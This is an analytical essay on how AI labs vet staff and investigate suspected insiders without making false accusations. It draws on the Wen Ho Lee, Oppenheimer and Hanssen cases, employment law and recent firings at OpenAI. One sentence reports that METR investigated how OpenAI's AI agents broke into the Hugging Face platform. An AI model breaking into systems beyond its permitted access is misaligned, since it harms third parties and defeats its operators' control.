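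A lab has to obey export restrictions, but applying one to an employee is not an accusation. The lab should tell affected employees and their managers that the law requires the restriction, and should keep it out of the employees' security records. Otherwise, someone reviewing a file years later might see that the employee had lost access to a sensitive model and assume the employee had been under suspicion.

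### Contacts and conduct

Export law also has a more precise test than nationality for certain transfers of military technology. In these cases, nationality alone does not bar someone from access, and the employer can instead screen for "substantive contacts" with particular countries, such as regular travel, continuing contact with government agents, and business or financial ties. Just Security recommends a similar approach for AI labs, though the same body of law has a policy of denying licences for Chinese nationals.

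Screening people for foreign contacts can still turn into screening them by nationality. Someone with parents in Chengdu will visit and phone them, and perhaps send them money. All three follow from having family there, so they are not independent grounds for suspicion. It is more useful to ask which contacts would be surprising in an innocent person with the same family.

The table uses invented figures for the group of 1,000 in the earlier example, where one person in 1,000 is an insider.

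| Evidence about a member of the group | Share of insiders | Share of innocent members | Likelihood ratio | Chance of guilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular visits to family abroad | 60% | 50% | 1.2 | 0.1% |
| Job offer from a foreign company | 60% | 30% | 2 | 0.2% |
| Hidden paid post abroad | 20% | 0.1% | 200 | 17% |
| Unexplained bulk copying of files | 50% | 0.1% | 500 | 33% |

Someone outside the group who copied files in the same way would have about a 5% chance of being guilty, because the starting odds are lower. This difference is a fair argument for treating nationality as evidence, but either figure would justify a quiet inquiry and not an accusation. If the inquiry finds a second, independent piece of evidence that is equally strong, the chances rise to 99.6% for the employee in the group and 96% for the one outside it, so background hardly matters. Before then, an investigator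 who assumes a tenfold difference in starting odds without good data could easily be too suspicious of one employee and not suspicious enough of the other.

Specific contacts can also reveal a recruitment attempt before serious harm occurs. In 2017 Xu Yanjun's network invited a Chinese-born engineer at GE Aviation to lecture in Nanjing and paid his expenses. By the time Xu asked him for technical information, the engineer was cooperating with the FBI. Belgian police arrested Xu in 2018 when he travelled to meet the engineer.

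## What vetting and accusations do to trust, reporting and staff departures

Investigators caught Xu Yanjun because an engineer cooperated with them. Security offices depend on such help, but vetting and accusations can make staff less willing to give it.

The damage can take three forms. Some people leave, or never apply, because they can do similar work elsewhere with less risk of wrongful suspicion. Others stay but stop reporting mistakes and worries, because a report may start an inquiry into the person who made it. Staff may also stop following rules they find unfair or pointless, at least when nobody is checking. One effect can occur without the others. For example, a lab that pays very well may lose hardly anyone but still stop receiving reports of missing laptops.

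### Scientists of Chinese descent in the United States

Some of the best evidence on departures concerns the China Initiative. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of 1,304 researchers of Chinese descent at American universities, conducted between December 2021 and March 2022. Of those surveyed, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers, 42% were afraid to conduct research, and 61% had thought about leaving the country, yet 89% wanted to contribute to American leadership in science.

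These figures probably overstate the initiative's effect. The Asian American Scholar Forum, founded in response to the arrest of MIT engineer Gang Chen, distributed the survey through its members and through Chinese American professional associations. People who felt the initiative had harmed them were more likely to answer, and respondents knew the survey's purpose. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that both problems would exaggerate the harm, though two similar surveys gave consistent results. The survey also has no answers from before 2018, so it is unclear how many of the 61% would have thought about leaving anyway. Respondents who felt unsafe blamed anti-Asian hate and violence (65%) almost as often as government investigations (67%).

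Among respondents who had held federal grants, 45% said they now wanted to avoid applying for them. Of the 445 who intended to avoid applying, 84% feared legal liability for mistakes in forms and disclosures, and 66% worried that their work with Chinese colleagues would bring them under suspicion. Departure statistics would not include these people, because they kept their jobs and gave up only the work that exposed them to scrutiny. A researcher at an AI lab might similarly turn down a sensitive project without telling anyone why.

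Xie and colleagues measured departures using a database of scientific papers. They counted scientists with Chinese surnames who had first published from an American institution and later dropped their American affiliation for a Chinese one. The table adds up their yearly figures across all fields.

| Year | Scientists who moved to China | Increase over the previous three years |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 490 | |
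| 2015 | 715 | 225 (46%) |
| 2018 | 1,062 | 347 (49%) |
| 2021 | 1,490 | 428 (40%) |

Xie and colleagues concluded that departures sped up after 2018. The yearly number rose by more than before, but the percentage increase was slightly smaller. If departures had kept rising by their average yearly increase from 2010 to 2018, about 1,320 scientists would have left in 2021, 170 fewer than did. If they had kept growing by the same percentage each year, about 1,580 would have left, 90 more than did. The apparent effect of the initiative therefore depends on which trend would have continued without it.

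The pandemic also disrupted travel in these years. Because the method dates a move by a scientist's later papers, some of those counted in 2021 had moved earlier. The study is good evidence that many scientists were afraid, but much weaker evidence that fear made them leave. Xie and colleagues note that the number who returned to China is very small compared with the number who stayed.

### The weapons laboratories after 1999

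Los Alamos dismissed Wen Ho Lee in March 1999 and stopped hiring foreign nationals that November. In December the laboratory's director, John Browne, said that applications from Chinese and Indian postdoctoral researchers had "dropped off precipitously" in the last few months, though he added that this might be chance (*Los Alamos Director Talks About Security Problems, Morale, and Recruiting Young Scientists*, Physics Today, 2000). Indian scientists had much less reason than Chinese scientists to fear being accused of spying for China. If the drop among Indian applicants was not chance, the new restrictions on foreigners probably explain more of it than fear of accusation does.

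Route Fifty's *Energy labs tighten up* (2000) reported that the hiring ban had little effect on that December's round of postdoctoral fellowships, in which only three of the 56 applicants were foreign nationals. But the ban may already have discouraged foreigners from applying.

Individual teams also lost people because of the restrictions and the discomfort. The Christian Science Monitor's *After spy charges, foreigners feel unwelcome at labs* reports that Joe Thompson, a physicist at Los Alamos, lost one foreign scientist who no longer felt comfortable there, and that he had to withdraw a job offer to another researcher he had been trying to recruit for almost a year. Reassuring staff might have kept the scientist who left, but it would not have prevented the withdrawal of the job offer.

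American citizens stayed away too. Democracy Now!'s *Downloading While Asian* reported that two scholarly organizations had called on Asian American scientists to boycott jobs at federal laboratories. By September 2000, the overall number and quality of applicants to Los Alamos had held up, but a laboratory spokesman, who gave no figures, said that almost no Asians or Asian Americans were accepting its most prestigious positions any longer, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *At labs, tighter security poses security threat*. The decline among Asian Americans is the clearest sign that the Lee case itself drove people away, since a ban on hiring foreigners cannot explain why citizens refused jobs.

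Other departures had more ordinary causes. Los Alamos was losing computer scientists at twice the rate of other staff, and one employee blamed an "emphasis on punishment" for the loss of half of them in three years. But those three years began in about 1997, well before the Lee case became public, and technology companies were offering much higher pay. A vice-president of Sandia, another weapons laboratory, said at a hearing that recruiters had to compete with stock options (Fleck, 2000, *Labs Report Hires, Morale Plummeting*). Sandia had hired fewer than 100 people that year, down from more than 400 the year before, because of budget problems.

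The weapons complex as a whole did not suffer a lasting exodus of staff either. GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2005), a report by Congress's auditors, found a turnover rate of 3.92% among workers with critical skills between 2000 and 2003. Sandia hired 866 such workers in that period and lost 438. But Los Alamos had no usable data for 2000 and 2001, when any effect of the Lee case would have been strongest.

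### Resistance to the polygraph

The Energy Department had never used polygraphs to screen its staff before 1999. It began with about 800 employees that March and proposed in August to test 3,000. In the autumn Congress directed it to cover 13,000, according to the Congressional Research Service. In December Energy Secretary Bill Richardson said that testing 800 would be enough. Browne told Physics Today that the announcement had helped morale. The next year Congress overruled Richardson and added about 5,000 laboratory employees, according to AIP's *Report Finds Declining Morale at Nuclear Weapons Lab* (2000).

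An employee group at the Livermore laboratory collected 466 signatures against the polygraph tests, and staff spoke at public hearings at all the laboratories. Browne heard two main objections. Many scientists doubted that the polygraph worked, and the National Research Council later largely confirmed their doubts. Many also felt that the government was showing distrust of people who had already undergone thorough background investigations. They had accepted those intrusive investigations, so they did not object to all vetting. An employer should expect more resistance to a test that its own scientists can show to be unreliable than to a request for bank records.

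### Why people stop reporting

On May 7, 2000, members of an emergency team at Los Alamos noticed that two hard drives containing nuclear weapons data were missing. The rules required them to report this within eight hours, but senior managers did not hear of it until June 1. The drives turned up on June 16 behind a photocopier.

Baker and Hamilton (2000) reviewed the disappearance of the drives for the government in *Science and Security in the Service of the Nation*. They could not establish what had happened, but they found that fear of prosecution was making staff less candid with security officials. Lee was in jail awaiting trial when the drives disappeared. The FBI later questioned staff about the loss, and some of them took out second mortgages to pay for lawyers.

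Fear discourages reporting because a report can harm the employee immediately, while its benefit is uncertain. An employee who reports a missing drive starts an inquiry at once, with himself as an obvious suspect. If he keeps quiet and searches for another day, he may find it. Harsher punishment for honest mistakes makes that delay more tempting. One employee told the reviewers that a regional office had encouraged staff to report more violations, and that reports had risen sharply, but then "they started coming after us". Another said, "I ain't gonna talk to anybody".

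These comments show that some staff were afraid, but not that fear delayed the report. Baker and Hamilton deliberately did not interview the people directly involved. Other employees argued that the drives did not count as missing until the team had checked whether another laboratory had them. Responsibility for security was also so confused that the University of California, which ran Los Alamos, seemed hardly aware of its own role.

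Late reports also make false accusations more likely. Nobody could say when the drives had last been in place, so they might have been missing since January. Investigators had to consider everyone who had access during those five months.

Unreported mistakes also make it harder to find a thief. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI lab has 100 accidental losses or misplaced files a year and one theft. If staff report and explain 90 of the accidents, investigators are left with 11 unexplained incidents, one of which is the theft. If fear reduces the number of reports to 50, they are left with 51. They then have to look into 40 more honest mistakes, some of which will resemble espionage.

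Baker and Hamilton recommended that the department end its "zero tolerance" policy but still prosecute crimes. A thief could abuse this leniency by reporting a theft as an accident, but investigators would at least learn from a prompt report what was missing and when, and could check those details against other records.

### Rules that staff find unfair or pointless

People will often follow a rule unsupervised if they believe it protects something valuable. If the rule seems pointless, their main reason to comply is the risk of getting caught. Baker and Hamilton describe staff who could not run programs they needed because these took longer than the time between bathroom breaks. Employees who want to finish their work then have a strong reason to break the rule, and they may get into the habit of breaking rules that matter.

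John Hamre, who led a 19-member commission on security at the Energy Department's laboratories, found that security staff and scientists distrusted each other. In "Science and Security at Risk," published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, he reported that security staff thought scientists did not take threats seriously and needed detailed rules. The scientists thought the rules were designed to demonstrate compliance and did little to protect secrets. Hamre was convinced that scientists would protect secrets if they had clear procedures that they had helped make. He based this judgment on interviews and visits, and the commission did not test it by comparing how well staff followed different kinds of rules.

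Research on ordinary workplaces offers some support. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) pooled earlier studies and found that electronically monitored employees were slightly less satisfied with their jobs and slightly more stressed. Ethical Systems' *Workplace Surveillance*, a research summary, reports that counterproductive behaviour at work is sometimes more common under monitoring. In one study it covers, people were less willing to accept a job at a company described as monitoring its staff heavily, and thought the company less ethical even when it gave the usual justifications.

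The link with bad behaviour does not prove that monitoring causes it, because employers may monitor more closely where staff already misbehave. Much workplace monitoring aims to make people work harder, and employees may resent that more than an alarm on model weight files. An AI lab can conclude from this research that monitoring has some drawbacks and that explaining it may not remove them, but should not assume that its own staff would react the same way.

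### Where AI researchers choose to work

The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang, compared where leading AI researchers worked in 2022 and 2025. The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* reported that China's share rose from 27.1% to 40.6%, while the American share fell from 46.4% to 34.2%. The 2025 sample was 10,280 researchers with papers accepted by NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference.

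People who had worked in the United States and left may not account for much of the change in these figures. Nearly 60% of the 2025 authors had earned their first degrees in China, and 69% of authors with Chinese degrees worked there, up from 57% in 2022, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026). If the proportion had stayed at 57%, China's share would still have risen to about 34%. About half the increase therefore came from the conference accepting more authors educated in China. The other half came from a larger share of them working in China, and many of those may never have left.

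Most Chinese researchers who were already established in the United States have stayed. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, followed 100 who worked at American institutions and had papers accepted at the conference in 2019. By 2025, 87 were still in the country and ten had returned to China, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. Because the sample is small, the true rate of return over those six years could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 18%, though even 18% would not amount to an exodus.

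The two studies are compatible. Someone with a job, a home and children at school in California has more to lose by moving than a new graduate in Beijing deciding where to start a career. If suspicion is driving talent away from American labs, the loss is probably greatest among people who never apply, and a lab's departure records would not show it.

But pay, opportunity and visas also affect these decisions. The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026) reported that Ma described the shift as both push and pull, and pointed to China's "formidable" AI industry. The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025) reported that Chinese researchers in the United States often have trouble getting visas and hesitate to travel in case officials refuse to let them back in. That fear may deter newcomers while keeping those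 already there from leaving, so high retention does not show that people feel welcome.

First-hand statements from people who left can help separate the causes of departures, but few are public. The physicist Yao Shunyu, who moved from Anthropic to Google DeepMind in 2025, wrote that his disagreement with Anthropic's public statements about China accounted for about 40% of his decision. Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in 2026 over the risks of AI, said there was "maybe excessive paranoia" about China and OpenAI, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He worried that this attitude could help justify racing ahead. Neither statement shows that vetting drove anyone out. Yao also stayed in the American industry, so Anthropic lost a researcher without China benefiting.

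Other people's accounts of why a scientist left are less reliable. The computer scientist Song-Chun Zhu announced in 2019 that he would return to China, and now leads an AI institute at Peking University. Xie and colleagues attribute his return to the China Initiative, but they cite a social media article thanking Donald Trump for such returns, not a statement by Zhu.

A better study would compare similar researchers at labs that pay about the same but vet their staff differently, before and after one lab changes its rules. Comparing Chinese and Indian staff at the same lab would also help, because both groups depend on visas but security officers are less likely to suspect Indians of spying for China.

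### The costs of too little vetting

Despite these effects, the FBI's experience before 2001 is a strong argument against vetting people less. The bureau's trust in its own agents helped Robert Hanssen keep spying and left Brian Kelley under suspicion in his place.

Browne defended his staff at Los Alamos by saying they had created the secrets the country wanted to protect. That is a good reason to respect them, but weak evidence that none of them would take those secrets. Lee had copied large numbers of weapons files at the laboratory without anyone stopping him.

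Weak security can also lead to harsh security later. Baker and Hamilton cite a presidential panel that analysed about 115 reports and investigations from the previous twenty years and found chronic problems at the weapons laboratories. When a scandal forced the government to act, it imposed a hiring ban, polygraph tests and frequently changing rules within about a year. This haste caused some of the damage to morale. If the department had acted on the earlier warnings, it could have introduced better controls gradually and consulted the people affected.

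Some staff at Los Alamos wanted stricter vetting. One told Baker and Hamilton that background investigations had deteriorated and that the laboratory's highest clearance was "not worth what it used to be". This employee wanted people with lower clearances out of the building so that colleagues could speak freely. AI researchers might value good vetting for the same reason, and because a theft could give a rival years of their work. Hamre thought that organizations should trust the people they clear but check periodically that the trust is still justified.

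Vetting has drawbacks even when staff support it. GAO found that new employees at the weapons laboratories waited one to two years for a security clearance and could not do the work they were hired for in the meantime. If vetting took that long at an AI lab, the lab would release several generations of models before a new researcher could work on one.

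## Fair treatment of a suspect while an inquiry is under way

Telling a suspect everything is risky because a guilty one may destroy evidence. Wen Ho Lee deleted files after his polygraph test. But an innocent suspect who is told nothing cannot correct mistakes that nobody else can see. Joseph Rotblat could disprove the invented conversations in his security file because the file gave their dates.

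The conflict between secrecy and fairness to the suspect is largely about timing. Once investigators have copied the relevant logs and devices, a suspect can do much less damage to the evidence, and the case for secrecy weakens, though a guilty suspect might still work out how investigators caught them or warn an accomplice.

### Security clearances and private employment

Executive Order 12968, issued in 1995, entitles US federal employees who stand to lose a security clearance to a written explanation as detailed as national security permits, and to many of the documents behind the decision. They can hire a lawyer, reply in writing, appear in person, and appeal to a panel of at least three people, two of them from outside the security field. But the head of an agency can deny any of these rights by certifying that granting it would damage national security.

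Officials judge each case by the 13 guidelines of Security Executive Agent Directive 4 (SEAD-4), which cover matters such as foreign influence, debt and the handling of protected information. Each guideline lists facts that raise a concern and facts that reduce it. Debt counts for less, for example, if it came from illness or divorce and the person is dealing with it responsibly. Officials must resolve any remaining doubt in favour of national security. This rule is defensible when deciding who may see secrets, but it would be a very bad way to decide whether someone stole them, because there is some doubt about almost everyone. Just Security recommends that AI labs adapt the guidelines for their most sensitive roles. A lab that does so should tell its staff that losing access under them is not a finding of misconduct.

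Courts rarely examine whether a clearance decision was right. Thomas Egan worked at a submarine base in Washington State. The Navy refused him a clearance because of his criminal record and past drinking, then dismissed him because his job required one. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held by five votes to three that the board which hears federal employees' appeals could check whether the Navy had followed its procedures, but not whether Egan was a security risk. The Court reasoned that a clearance decision is a prediction of future behaviour, which outsiders lack the expertise to second-guess. Employees can still bring some constitutional claims.

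The Court's reasoning is stronger for predictions than for facts. A judge may be poorly placed to predict whether someone with relatives in Moscow will give in to pressure, but can decide whether that person met a Russian diplomat on a particular day. Many of the errors in cases like Brian Kelley's concern facts like whether such a meeting took place.

Most staff at a private lab have no right to a hearing. California employers can generally dismiss people without giving a reason, unless a contract prevents it or the real reason is illegal, such as discrimination or retaliation. Private lab employees have one advantage over federal employees, because a court can examine the employer's motives in a retaliation case.

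In *Cotran v. Rollins Hudig Hall* (1998), the California Supreme Court set a useful standard for employers that have promised to dismiss people only for good cause. The employer must have concluded honestly, and on substantial evidence, that the misconduct happened, after telling the employee about the claim and giving them a chance to respond. It doesn't have to prove the misconduct, so it can meet the standard and still be wrong. A lab could voluntarily adopt the same standard with little difficulty.

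### J. Robert Oppenheimer's hearing

Oppenheimer's 1954 hearing shows that written charges, lawyers and witnesses do not guarantee a fair process. He was a consultant to the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that had taken over the nuclear weapons programme. In November 1953 a former congressional aide, William Borden, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. President Eisenhower ordered officials to cut off his access to secrets, and in December the commission sent him a list of charges.

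All but one of the charges against J. Robert Oppenheimer concerned his communist associations and related matters, including his lie to security officers in 1943 about a friend's approach to him. The Atomic Energy Commission had known most of this when it confirmed his clearance in 1947. The remaining charge was that he had opposed developing the hydrogen bomb.

Oppenheimer's hearing lasted almost four weeks, and most of the witnesses supported him. But the three board members had spent the week before it reading his FBI file with the commission's lawyer, Roger Robb. Oppenheimer's lawyer, Lloyd Garrison, never saw that file. Garrison at first decided not to apply for a clearance. He later changed his mind, but the commission did not grant him one in time, so he had to leave the room when classified matters came up. The FBI also tapped Oppenheimer's telephone and passed on what it learned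 about his discussions with his lawyers.

Robb used the imbalance to surprise Oppenheimer. He questioned him about the 1943 interview while holding a transcript of a secret recording that Oppenheimer did not know existed. Oppenheimer admitted that he had invented much of what he told the officers. The admission added little to the evidence, because the commission had known about the lie for years. It mostly showed that Oppenheimer could not remember precisely what he had said eleven years before, though it was damaging enough that a defender of secrecy could say surprise worked.

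The board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The commission's general manager then sent the commissioners a memorandum that shifted the case's emphasis toward Oppenheimer's honesty, and Oppenheimer's lawyers had no chance to answer it. The commission voted four to one against him on June 29, 1954, although it could have let his consulting contract expire the next day. It had also published the transcript, even though the board had told witnesses that their testimony would be confidential.

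In December 2022 Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the decision against Oppenheimer. She found that the commission had broken its own rules, and that more evidence of bias and unfairness had emerged since. She ruled only on the process, not on whether he should have had a clearance. That was sensible, because a fair board might also have refused him one, given his 1943 lie and his continued contact with the friend involved.

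Today's rules would have helped him only partly. He would have had a stronger claim to see the documents and a right to appeal to people outside the security field. But officials could still have kept classified evidence from a lawyer without a clearance, and under *Egan* the courts would probably have refused to consider whether he was a risk. If a lab cannot show some of the evidence to the suspect's lawyer, it can at least show that evidence to a cleared lawyer who represents the suspect's interests and has no other part in the case.

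### California's law on background reports

California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA) applies when an employer pays an outside firm to report on someone's character, reputation and way of life. For an ordinary background check, section 1786.16 of the California Civil Code requires the employer to disclose the check in a separate document, describe its nature and scope, and obtain the person's written consent. If the person asks for a copy of the report, the employer must send one within three business days of receiving the report.

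Lyons (2026), in *Written Testimony Before the Senate Judiciary Committee*, asked Congress to override such laws. Lyons is a former CIA officer whose organization, the 2430 Group, helps companies counter economic espionage. He argued that ICRAA in effect prevents checks for foreign influence, because a counterintelligence assessment "is not something that should be shared with the employment candidate". He also said that a technology company cannot easily find out whether a new employee is also paid by a programme linked to the Chinese military.

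The objection has some merit. A real agent who read such a report would learn which parts of the cover story had failed, and so would the agent's intelligence service. Asking for consent also warns the agent that a check is coming, though most applicants for sensitive jobs expect one anyway.

But ICRAA is less of an obstacle than Lyons suggests. Its notice, consent and copying rules do not apply when an employer orders a report because it suspects the employee of wrongdoing, so they affect routine screening but not a leak inquiry with a named suspect. Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2024), a law firm's guide, notes that some duties still apply if the employer then acts against the employee, and that ICRAA also covers some of an employer's own searches of public records. According to the California Civil Code (2009), the person's copy of a report must include the finding, but the firm that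 wrote it can keep its sources, including an informant's name, secret unless the person sues.

The exemption leaves a suspect with fewer rights than an applicant whom nobody suspects. An employer could abuse it by claiming suspicion to justify a routine check. Requiring investigators to write down and date the basis for their suspicion before they order the report would make this harder.

The best reply to Lyons is that disclosure catches errors. According to section 1786 of the California Civil Code, the legislature wanted people to receive copies of their reports because identity theft can go unnoticed for years. Firms must warn people that a report may wrongly attribute an identity thief's crimes to the victim. If someone disputes an item, the firm generally has 30 days to reinvestigate or delete it. Damaging claims from an interview with a neighbour or colleague need confirmation from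 a second source with independent knowledge, unless the person interviewed is the best possible source. This guards against treating a rumour as confirmed because several people repeat it.

Counterintelligence checks have a similar weakness because many people share a name, especially once it has been converted from Chinese characters to the Roman alphabet. In the earlier example, a hidden paid post abroad meant a 17% chance of guilt, assuming that only one innocent person in 1,000 had such a post. If the check also mistakes 1% of people for a namesake who holds one, the chance that someone with a match is guilty falls to about 2%. If disclosure lets nine in ten of those wrongly matched clear up the mistake, the chance rises to about 9% for the people who remain. Disclosure therefore also makes the check better at finding insiders.

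Just Security suggests that the government could do some of the vetting, keep sensitive information to itself and send the lab only a recommendation on access. It also suggests that Congress could override the state's procedures for a small set of sensitive AI roles and leave them in place for other roles. The narrow override is reasonable if other safeguards replace the procedures it removes. A recommendation without reasons would be worse than the federal clearance system, because the employee would have no specific claim to answer and the lab could not check the recommendation. The government could withhold how it learned of a foreign post and still tell the employee which post it believes they hold.

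### When the leaker may be a whistleblower

Investigators in a leak inquiry look for whoever disclosed something, so they can find a whistleblower as easily as a thief. OpenAI's dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 shows how hard it can be for outsiders to tell the two kinds of case apart.

Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much smarter than people. According to Goldman (2025), in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy…*, OpenAI's official reason for firing him was that he had leaked internal information. Aschenbrenner says the "leak" was a brainstorming document on safety and security that he had shared with three outside researchers for feedback. He says this was normal practice at the time and that he had removed anything sensitive. When he asked what was sensitive, the company reportedly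 pointed to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028. He replied that OpenAI had already published a similar timeline.

He believes the real reason was an earlier memo in which he called OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors stealing model weights or key algorithms. According to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, he sent it to some board members after a major security incident and then received a formal warning. He says the company later told him the memo was why it fired him rather than warning him again. He also says a lawyer asked him whether he and his team were loyal to the company. OpenAI said the security concerns he raised "did not lead to his separation" and that it disagreed with many of his claims.

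Both sides could be partly right, since a company can have a real objection to a document and also punish the employee more harshly because of an earlier dispute. Aschenbrenner's account is detailed but rests mostly on his own word. Questions about loyalty, if the lawyer asked them, had little to do with whether the document was sensitive. A written record of the rule he had broken, and of how OpenAI had treated others who broke it, would be better evidence than either side's statements. The accusation also became public. The first report, Woo and Palazzolo's *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*, relied on an unnamed person who knew about the dismissals.

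A similar dispute followed in autumn 2026, when OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said its investigation had confirmed that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that they had allegedly shared the information with an outside AI safety organization.

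Korbak, Wang and Balesni, whom OpenAI fired, say that they acted within the working norms of the time and deny being the source of a leak to The Information. Their work had involved outsiders: Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, an independent evaluator, during its investigation of how OpenAI's AI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three warned that colleagues no longer knew what was allowed. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that they called the stated reasons for their firing pretexts, which OpenAI denied.

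Outsiders cannot say who is right without knowing what the three shared. OpenAI would have a strong case if its written rules required approval and the three had knowingly avoided asking for it. Its case would be much weaker if staff had often shared similar material without approval and nobody had objected.

AI tools may make such inquiries more common by reducing the work involved. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, relaying a report in The Information, describes a tool for finding the source of leaks. OpenAI's security staff reportedly give the tool a news article, and it searches internal documents, Slack messages and email for the published information and lists who had access to it. It is unclear whether the tool has ever identified a leaker.

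Such a list is useful for starting an inquiry, but it includes only the people whose access left a written record. Suppose 50 people could open a document and another 150 heard its contents in a meeting. If all 200 were equally likely to have talked to a reporter, there would be a 75% chance that the source was not on the list. The search can also expose someone who wrote to a regulator or the company's board. Before anyone runs it, a lawyer outside the security team should check whether the disclosure might be legally protected and be able to stop the search.

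California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some of these people. It forbids developers of the most advanced AI models from retaliating against staff who report a reasonable belief that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Staff can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or people inside the company who have authority over them or the power to investigate. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

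The special protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected lawbreaking. Federal law also gives people immunity for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law.

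These laws generally don't protect someone who gives documents to journalists or an outside research group. Under SB 53, Aschenbrenner's memo to the board might have been protected if it concerned a catastrophic risk and his job was covered, but sharing a document with three outside researchers probably would not have been. This limit is understandable, since an employer can't protect secrets if staff may send them to anyone they trust. A lab that wants help from outside safety researchers therefore needs a quick way to approve what its staff may share.

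### Safeguards and their costs

Writing down rival explanations takes less effort than any other safeguard. Before each major step, investigators would record the best innocent explanation, the best alternative suspect, and what they would expect to find in each case. Such a record would have made it harder for the FBI to treat searches that found nothing against Kelley as a sign of his skill. The exercise takes hours, though it can become a formality if the same person writes every explanation. It also creates documents that a suspect's lawyers may later obtain and use. A company will dislike that, but the documents would also show that it had acted in good faith.

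A reviewer with no stake in the result can catch what the investigators miss, but only by reading the original evidence. The report that prosecutors received on Kelley left out important weaknesses in the case against him. The reviewer should not report to the head of the inquiry or have had access to the missing material, and should be able to send the case back to the investigators. Each additional person who knows about the inquiry makes the suspect more likely to hear of it, so one reviewer is better than a committee while the inquiry is secret.

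Time limits are harder to design. Empower Oversight, an advocacy group, published a statement by a former FBI employee who had told the Bureau that he was near the Capitol during the January 2021 riot. He says the Bureau suspended his clearance more than a year later, and that he had to retire early to pay his bills. This is only his account, but it shows how an open-ended suspension can end a career without any finding. But a patient spy such as Robert Hanssen can outlast a deadline. Deadlines can also rush a decision, as the expiry of Oppenheimer's contract may have done.

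A workable time limit would apply to the restrictions on the employee, not to the inquiry. The restrictions would end after 30 days, for example, unless the reviewer agreed in writing that new evidence or unfinished work justified another 30. Investigators could still keep the file and reopen it if new information emerged.

Employers should use reversible limits on access more than any other measure, because these can protect the organization before anyone knows who is guilty. Suppose, using invented figures, that losing access for a few weeks does an innocent employee 1 unit of harm, and that dismissal does a further 200. A thief with full access would do the lab 1,000 units of harm, and limiting access would prevent 950 of them. The limit is then worthwhile if the chance of guilt is above about 0.1%. Dismissal could prevent only the remaining 50 units, so it would be worthwhile only if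 the chance of guilt were above 80%. An employer that has already cut off a suspect's access has much less reason to hurry the rest of the case.

In the 5,000-person lab, all of the roughly 250 innocent people whom the first test flagged would exceed this low threshold, and the lab could not restrict that many engineers secretly or without disrupting its work. It would need to narrow the list first, or introduce a limit for everyone, such as requiring a second person to approve any copying of model weights.

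Confidential limits also involve some deception. The FBI promoted Hanssen to a post where it could watch him, which would have done little harm to an innocent man. A lab might similarly move an engineer to a project that does not require the weights. But the reason must be recorded. In the late 1980s, Hanssen's colleagues at FBI headquarters realized that he could not be trusted with highly sensitive information and tried informally to restrict his access. According to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General, nobody documented the breach behind this, and his access remained largely unchecked. A confidential record, open only to the investigators and the reviewer, would avoid both problems. If the inquiry clears the employee, the organization should restore the access and seal the record.

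Clearing someone publicly repairs more of the damage, but it can reveal a suspicion that few people knew about. The employee should choose whether the organization makes a statement and who receives it. The statement should explain what investigators checked and why they no longer suspect the person. Saying only "We found insufficient evidence" would leave colleagues wondering whether the person was guilty. If the real culprit is still unknown, the organization cannot honestly promise never to investigate the person again, but it can end the restrictions and say that it has no reason to treat the person differently from anyone else.

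Such statements often come too late. In 1963 the government gave Oppenheimer the Enrico Fermi Award, a high honour for work on nuclear energy, but it did not restore his clearance. He died in 1967, 55 years before Granholm's order. The CIA could not compensate officers harmed by the mole hunt of the 1960s until Congress passed a law allowing it.

A lab could promise in advance to pay a wrongly accused employee's legal fees, lost salary and vested stock, and to offer the job back. This would cost little if false accusations were rare, and if they were common, the expense would give managers a reason to improve their methods. But the promise would also give the lab a reason not to admit its mistakes, so the reviewer, not the managers who made the accusation, should decide who qualifies.

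## How an AI lab can vet staff and limit false accusations

A lab can avoid many false accusations by deciding, before anything goes missing, who needs access to its secrets and how thoroughly to vet those people. Doing this early matters because compensating a wrongly accused employee does not undo the accusation.

### What labs do now

*AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes a *Financial Times* article about the largest companies' defences. OpenAI has hired people from the CIA, and in August 2025 it appointed Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, as head of corporate security. It has closed off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces", and it separates private meeting rooms from public ones and applies different access rules to them. It is unclear how much of this was in place when OpenAI's staff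 found the recording device in September 2026.

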